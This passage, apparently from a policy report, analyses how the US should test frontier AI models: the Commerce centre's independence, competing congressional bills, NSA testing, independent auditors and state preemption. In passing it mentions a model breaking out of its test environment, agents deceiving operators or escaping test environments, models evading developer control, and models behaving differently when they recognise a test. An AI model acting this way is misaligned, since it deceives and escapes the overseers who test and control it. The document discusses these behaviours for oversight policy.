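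But better coordination doesn't require the White House to supervise the testers. The centre could brief Kratsios and Cairncross every week while its officials continued to answer to NIST's director. The change matters most when a result is inconvenient, for instance if a model fails a test just after the president has praised the company that made it. An official whose boss works in the White House then has more to lose by insisting on the result.

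No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding. The fear that the centre will be muted has better support, because Cairncross reportedly helped to order the pause in June, four months before news of the planned move. So the White House could already keep the centre's work from the public. The new arrangement could extend White House influence to earlier decisions, such as which models to test and how to word the conclusions, where outsiders would find it much harder to detect. An informal arrangement makes detection harder still, since it may leave no written record of who approved what.

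### Signs of independent results

Outsiders can't watch the centre at work, but they can look for several signs in what it publishes and what the government does next.

- The centre publishes results that its superiors would not have wanted. Its finding that a DeepSeek model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on most tests is a modest example. A report on a serious fault in a leading American model would be a much better one.
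- It commits to its tests before it sees the results. NIST says the centre did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Publishing a dated plan, or lodging one with an outside body, would let others confirm it.
- It explains why a subject has disappeared. If one report covers censorship and the next does not, readers should be told whether the centre skipped the test or withheld the result.
- A tester with a different boss gets a similar answer. UK AISI's separate finding on GLM-5.2 is reassuring for this reason. A joint report is weaker evidence, because the two teams agree on the wording.
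- Reports come out at a steady pace whatever they contain. To make delays visible, the centre would have to announce each test when it begins, or at least when it ends.
- Each report names the officials who approved it and discloses whether anyone outside NIST asked for changes.
- Restrictions follow published findings and apply equally to similar models. The Fable order had neither quality. The government released no test to support it, and left GPT-5.5 on the market although, by Anthropic's account, it could find the same flaws.

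## Proposals for who should test and with what powers

Most of the plans before Congress would give the Commerce Department a lasting role in AI testing. Their sponsors disagree about whether tests should be compulsory and whether anyone should be able to stop a release. None had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

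### Voluntary testing

The White House and some congressional Republicans favour voluntary standards and what Trump calls "self-policing". Their best argument is that a developer can rewrite a test in the week it stops working, while a legal definition can take years to settle. In 2022, for example, Congress passed a law to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents, and four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents count. The example comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses it instead to argue that Congress should define terms carefully.

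Sara Jacobs, a Democratic congresswoman from California, objects that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups called recent voluntary commitments a step forward but said they will "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

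Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that companies do act on their own tests. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without any known order to. But a company can act only on the faults it finds, and Anthropic took about seven months to find Claude's January break-in.

### A permanent centre without power over releases

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the Commerce centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A later administration could then not close it without Congress's approval. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress allowed for 2026, as Roll Call reported.

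Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities. He proposed amendments to give the centre $100 million a year and remove a cap on how many technical experts it could hire, but withdrew both. He said it wasn't yet possible to know how much money the centre needs "to do its job". Funding of $20 million a year comes to $120 million over six years, which is about what the UK's institute spends in 16 months.

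A centre without power over releases might have little effect on a developer determined to release a model. OpenAI has proposed a stronger version, in which the centre must evaluate each frontier model before release but can't block it. If the centre misses a deadline, the developer can release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that such a requirement is only as effective as the centre's capacity allows.

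Suppose the centre has three teams, each team needs four weeks to test a model, and the deadline is also four weeks. The teams could test 39 models a year, but if five companies submit models in the same week, two will reach the market untested. Companies tend to launch close together, so the average workload is a poor guide to how many staff the centre would need.

Supporters can answer that a finding puts pressure on a developer even when the tester can't act on it. Federal buyers can refuse the model, and a developer that ignored a written warning would have trouble defending itself in court after an accident. This works only if other people learn of the finding. Given the instruction in June to pause public reports, a law that makes the centre permanent should also require it to publish at least a summary of each test.

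### A Commerce regulator that can stop a model

Jacobs and two colleagues want their planned SAFE AI Act to include "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". Obernolte's second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give the Commerce Secretary a similar power, according to a summary by the legislative tracking site PolicyRisk. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had also considered such a power.

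The Senate version would also have put a "duty of care" on developers, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could have asked them for proof that they were taking those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The negotiators also discussed a role for the federal courts (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026).

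Critics of such a power can point to June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline without publishing its reasons. Supporters can reply that officials already had that power under export law, and that a new statute could limit when they use it. The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) show what such a limit might look like. The emergency power covers an "imminent catastrophic risk". For a risk to be catastrophic, the model must be likely enough to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

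- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available;
- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as theft or extortion, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The June order would probably not have met this test. The Amazon report that prompted it described several software flaws and one piece of attack code, and no public evidence connects them to harm on that scale. But the bill would also have weakened Anthropic's main defence, that rival models could find the same flaws. It excludes information that people can easily get elsewhere, but other general-purpose AI models don't count as a source.

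Anthropic has reportedly given lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics called it autocratic and accused technology firms of setting acceptable body counts. The 50-person threshold in that article's headline had already appeared in the FRONTIER Act three months earlier. A better criticism is that a strict limit on one power does little if officials can still use another. Unless Congress also limits the use of export controls against AI models, the Commerce Department could send the same letter again.

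### Testing led by the NSA and the White House

Testing for some dangers requires secret knowledge. An aide to the Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee told Roll Call that testing whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon "might be something where you need national security expertise". The aide works for critics of the administration's approach, so the argument has support beyond the White House. The administration also argues that testers should be close to the officials who decide how to act on the results.

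The common objection is that the process is secret. In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, organisations argued that the government has "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters of the process", as quoted in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Officials could reasonably argue for hiding the test questions because a published benchmark would reveal to adversaries what the United States fears, but this doesn't explain why a developer shouldn't know which models are covered, how long a review can take or how to appeal.

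The same aide thought outside testers might be better at judging whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape test environments. The NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers would help less with that. It seems more sensible to have each danger tested by the body that knows most about it than to have one agency test for all of them, though someone would still have to combine the results.

### Independent assessors

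In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed adding an outside assessor to the classified process under Executive Order 14409. In the federation's paper, Mingyan Liu warns against accepting AI's important outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The Defense Department would choose assessors from its federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term research for the government under contracts that restrict outside work. Liu's examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

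The assessors would evaluate the models, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services after an outside assessment. NIST would also publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model.

Liu accepts that another step takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the research centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. A harder problem is that the NSA is also part of the Defense Department. Although the centres wouldn't need developers' money, they would be funded by the department whose agency they were checking. Congress could reduce this risk by funding the assessments separately and letting the assessors report disagreements to its intelligence committees.

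Private assessors may be independent of the government, but they need income from the industry. The FRONTIER Act would have Commerce license "independent verification organizations" and require them to disclose who funds them. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, has also called for "independent judges" of AI safety but has not said who would appoint or pay them.

### The bills compared

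Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the same committee, released a framework in October that relies on NIST standards and continuous testing. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes it. An older bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, summarised in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would instead send models to the Energy Department.

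| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | Cantwell framework | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Bill, July 2026 | Outline, November 2026 | Six principles, October 2026 | Bill, September 2025 |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Frontier models | Frontier models, including open-source ones | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Who tests | The developer and licensed verifiers | The developer, with an outside check | Government and third parties | The Energy Department |
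| Release | The developer decides, but Commerce can suspend a model in an emergency | The developer shows its safety work first, and officials can stop a model in an emergency | Not settled | Only for developers that take part in the tests |
| Penalties | Up to $10 million for breaking an emergency order, and possible criminal charges | Civil penalties | Possibly civil or criminal | At least $1 million a day |

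The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the recent proposals. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary. The under secretary would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive incident reports, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), published by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and an original cosponsor of the bill.

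The bill would require two kinds of outside check on developers. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check whether it followed that framework. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and protections were good enough. The second check covers a gap in ordinary audits, which a company can pass by following a weak framework.

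The developer may pay its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. Scale AI, for example, couldn't audit Meta, which owns 49% of it.

A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. It would keep the licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This rule would give verifiers a strong reason to record problems. It may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable fault, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

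The verifiers must apply a standard that is odd for a safety test. Protections are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing 10,000 deaths, or ten expected deaths, might pass if its medical uses were expected to save 100 lives. Testers can estimate parts of the risk, but they couldn't learn from a hacking or biology test how many lives the model will save.

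The thresholds also leave gaps. Because the "large" category requires both revenue and spending, a laboratory that had raised $3 billion but sold nothing would avoid those duties, however capable its model. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, a dangerous model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take 5 × 10^25 in two years and fall outside the law.

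If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 March 2027, its main rules would be due by 28 August, and developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire their first auditors. The companies in Trump's voluntary accord are supposed to hire auditors by the end of 2026. The earlier date helps the case for voluntary action, although auditors hired quickly may not find much if they have no standards to apply.

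The bill would require developers to report a loss of control even if it caused no harm. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets that to include a model breaking out of its test environment, which would cover OpenAI's July incident. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor of the June draft that preceded the bill, wanted to add language on containing models. A reporting duty wouldn't have revealed the January incident at Anthropic any sooner, because the company didn't know about it.

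### The fight over state law

The bills' effect on state law has caused at least as much argument as their testing rules. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier AI laws, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)). In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. They argued for a "clear national framework" in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

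Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called blocking state laws a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Some conservatives also objected. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework on frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its effect on state laws.

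The sponsors narrowed that part before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had criticised the draft but called the new version the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors go further and would let states add stronger protections.

A single national rule saves companies from reporting the same incident in several forms. But if the federal rule relies on voluntary tests and stops states from requiring more, it could leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now. A sensible compromise would be for federal law to replace a state duty only where it imposes one at least as strong.

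### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Cantwell could then return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST. Her framework has no legislative text yet, and an aide said it could become more than one bill. The SAFE AI Act also exists only as an outline, and its sponsors were still asking experts for advice in November.

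The FRONTIER Act, Obernolte's bill on the centre and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill will lapse unless they pass in the last weeks of the old Congress. The same applies to Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to permanently ban "superintelligence", in the older sense of AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Sponsors can reintroduce the bills, but committees would have to start over.

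Semafor reported that the most promising Senate talks, which involved Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so Democrats will still need Republican support for anything binding. Independent audits look like the easiest part to agree on, since Cruz, Cantwell and the sponsors of both House proposals all want some outside check. Funding the centre may be easier still, because Congress has to pass spending bills every year.

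### Whether outsiders find what companies miss

People who trust companies to test their own models tend to think outsiders would mostly repeat the same work, while supporters of government tests and independent audits expect outsiders to find different faults. The fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025 show that outsiders sometimes do, but a few examples can't show how often.

A simple experiment could give a better answer. The developer and an outside team would test the same version of a model separately, and each would give a third party a sealed list of the serious faults it found before seeing the other's list. Suppose the developer finds 40 faults, the outsiders find 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The outsiders found a quarter of the developer's faults. If the two searches were independent, they should also have found about a quarter of all the faults, so the total would be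 about 80. Together the teams found 50, so about 30 would remain undiscovered.

If 19 of the outsiders' 20 faults were already on the developer's list, the estimated total would be only about 42, and the outside test would have added little. This method, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, would probably underestimate the number of faults, because both teams tend to find the obvious ones first. But Congress would learn much more about the value of outside testing from repeating it across ten models than from more testimonials.

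### Whether a trusted partner can also be the enforcer

Developers give the Commerce centre more help than any law requires, and they might stop doing so if it could block a model's release. Supporters of a regulator reply that developers can ignore a tester whose findings no one can enforce.

Aviation is a counterexample to the argument that no body can both have power over companies' releases and get their cooperation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets safety standards, certifies each new aircraft design and can ground a plane. Manufacturers still give it huge amounts of technical data, because they can't sell a plane without FAA certification.

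A tester with enforcement powers may get less candour from companies. In the 1970s, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report near misses and their own mistakes, but pilots had reason not to confess to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports, while the FAA kept its enforcement powers. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports.

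The FAA's legal power to refuse approval did not make up for its dependence on Boeing's own checks of the 737 MAX. The agency lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, partly because it lacks the staff to do it all. A faulty flight-control system on the MAX contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. A House investigation found that some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on safety concerns. A Commerce regulator with a small staff could come to depend on AI companies' own tests in the same way.

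The comparison with aircraft certification fails in several ways. Certifying a new airliner takes years, while an AI model may lead its rivals for only a few months. Aviation standards also draw on a century of accidents, and AI has no similar record. Unlike a wing, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The FAA can ground every plane of one type, but no one can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

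Aviation's example supports keeping the centre as a confidential tester and giving another office the power to block. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by giving the emergency power to the Commerce Secretary. But the centre is in the same department, so the law would also need rules on which findings the centre must pass on. Without them, developers would have to guess, as they do now with export controls.

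Records of how developers cooperate with the centre would help settle the dispute. The centre could count how often developers gave it a version without safeguards, and how many days of access it got, before and after the June order. The European Commission, acting through the EU AI Office, can now also demand access to a model and order restrictions on it. In a year or two, researchers could compare what the same companies volunteer to that office and to the centre. A clear fall in cooperation with the centre after June, or much less help for the EU office than for the centre, would support keeping the roles apart.

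### Whether the agency that sets a standard should verify it

Liu wants outside assessors partly because the NSA may both set the threshold for a covered model and apply it. The strongest argument for the NSA doing both is that the people who write a classified test understand it best, and sharing it with another team increases the risk of a leak.

The FRONTIER Act would instead have the government set minimum requirements and each verifier propose its own tests for the under secretary to approve. This would let verifiers try new methods, but two of them could reach different conclusions about the same model because they ran different tests.

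The government could check whether separation matters by having a research centre repeat the NSA's tests on ten models without knowing the first results. Frequent disagreement would show that relying on one agency's results isn't enough. Complete agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive, since ten matching results are still consistent with a true disagreement rate as high as about 26% (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The government would have to repeat the exercise for several years and include models close to the threshold, where mistakes are most likely.

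### Whether delay costs more than error

Companies that resisted a 90-day review thought a long wait would do more damage than an occasional missed fault, while supporters of compulsory testing think the missed fault would do more. Which side is right depends on how much damage the worst accidents would do.

Suppose a 30-day wait costs a developer and its customers $20 million a day, or $600 million in all. Suppose also that a test has a 50% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise cause a $100 billion disaster. The wait is worthwhile if the chance that the model has such a fault is above 1.2% ($600 million ÷ (0.5 × $100 billion)). If the disaster would cost only $1 billion, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, the wait would cost more than the test could be expected to save, even if the model were certain to have the fault. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who imagine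 different disasters can disagree about the same 30-day wait.

The calculation also leaves out some considerations for and against delay. A delayed model can't help defenders find flaws in their own software, and a foreign rival may release a similar one in the meantime. But some harms, such as a pandemic, are hard to express in dollars.

Keeping a record of each review would provide better evidence. The record would need to include how many days the review delayed the release, which serious faults the testers found, and whether the developer would have found them anyway. If 50 reviews delayed releases by a month each and found nothing serious, Congress should shorten them or limit them to the most capable models. But finding one fault that could plausibly have caused a disaster would justify many months of delay, even if most reviews found nothing serious.

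Other safeguards can supplement testing before release. In Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI called such testing "important, but it is not enough" and urged lawmakers to add reporting of harmful events. If reports are reliable and models are released gradually, officials could accept a shorter wait before release for models that the developer can still withdraw, but not for open-weight ones.
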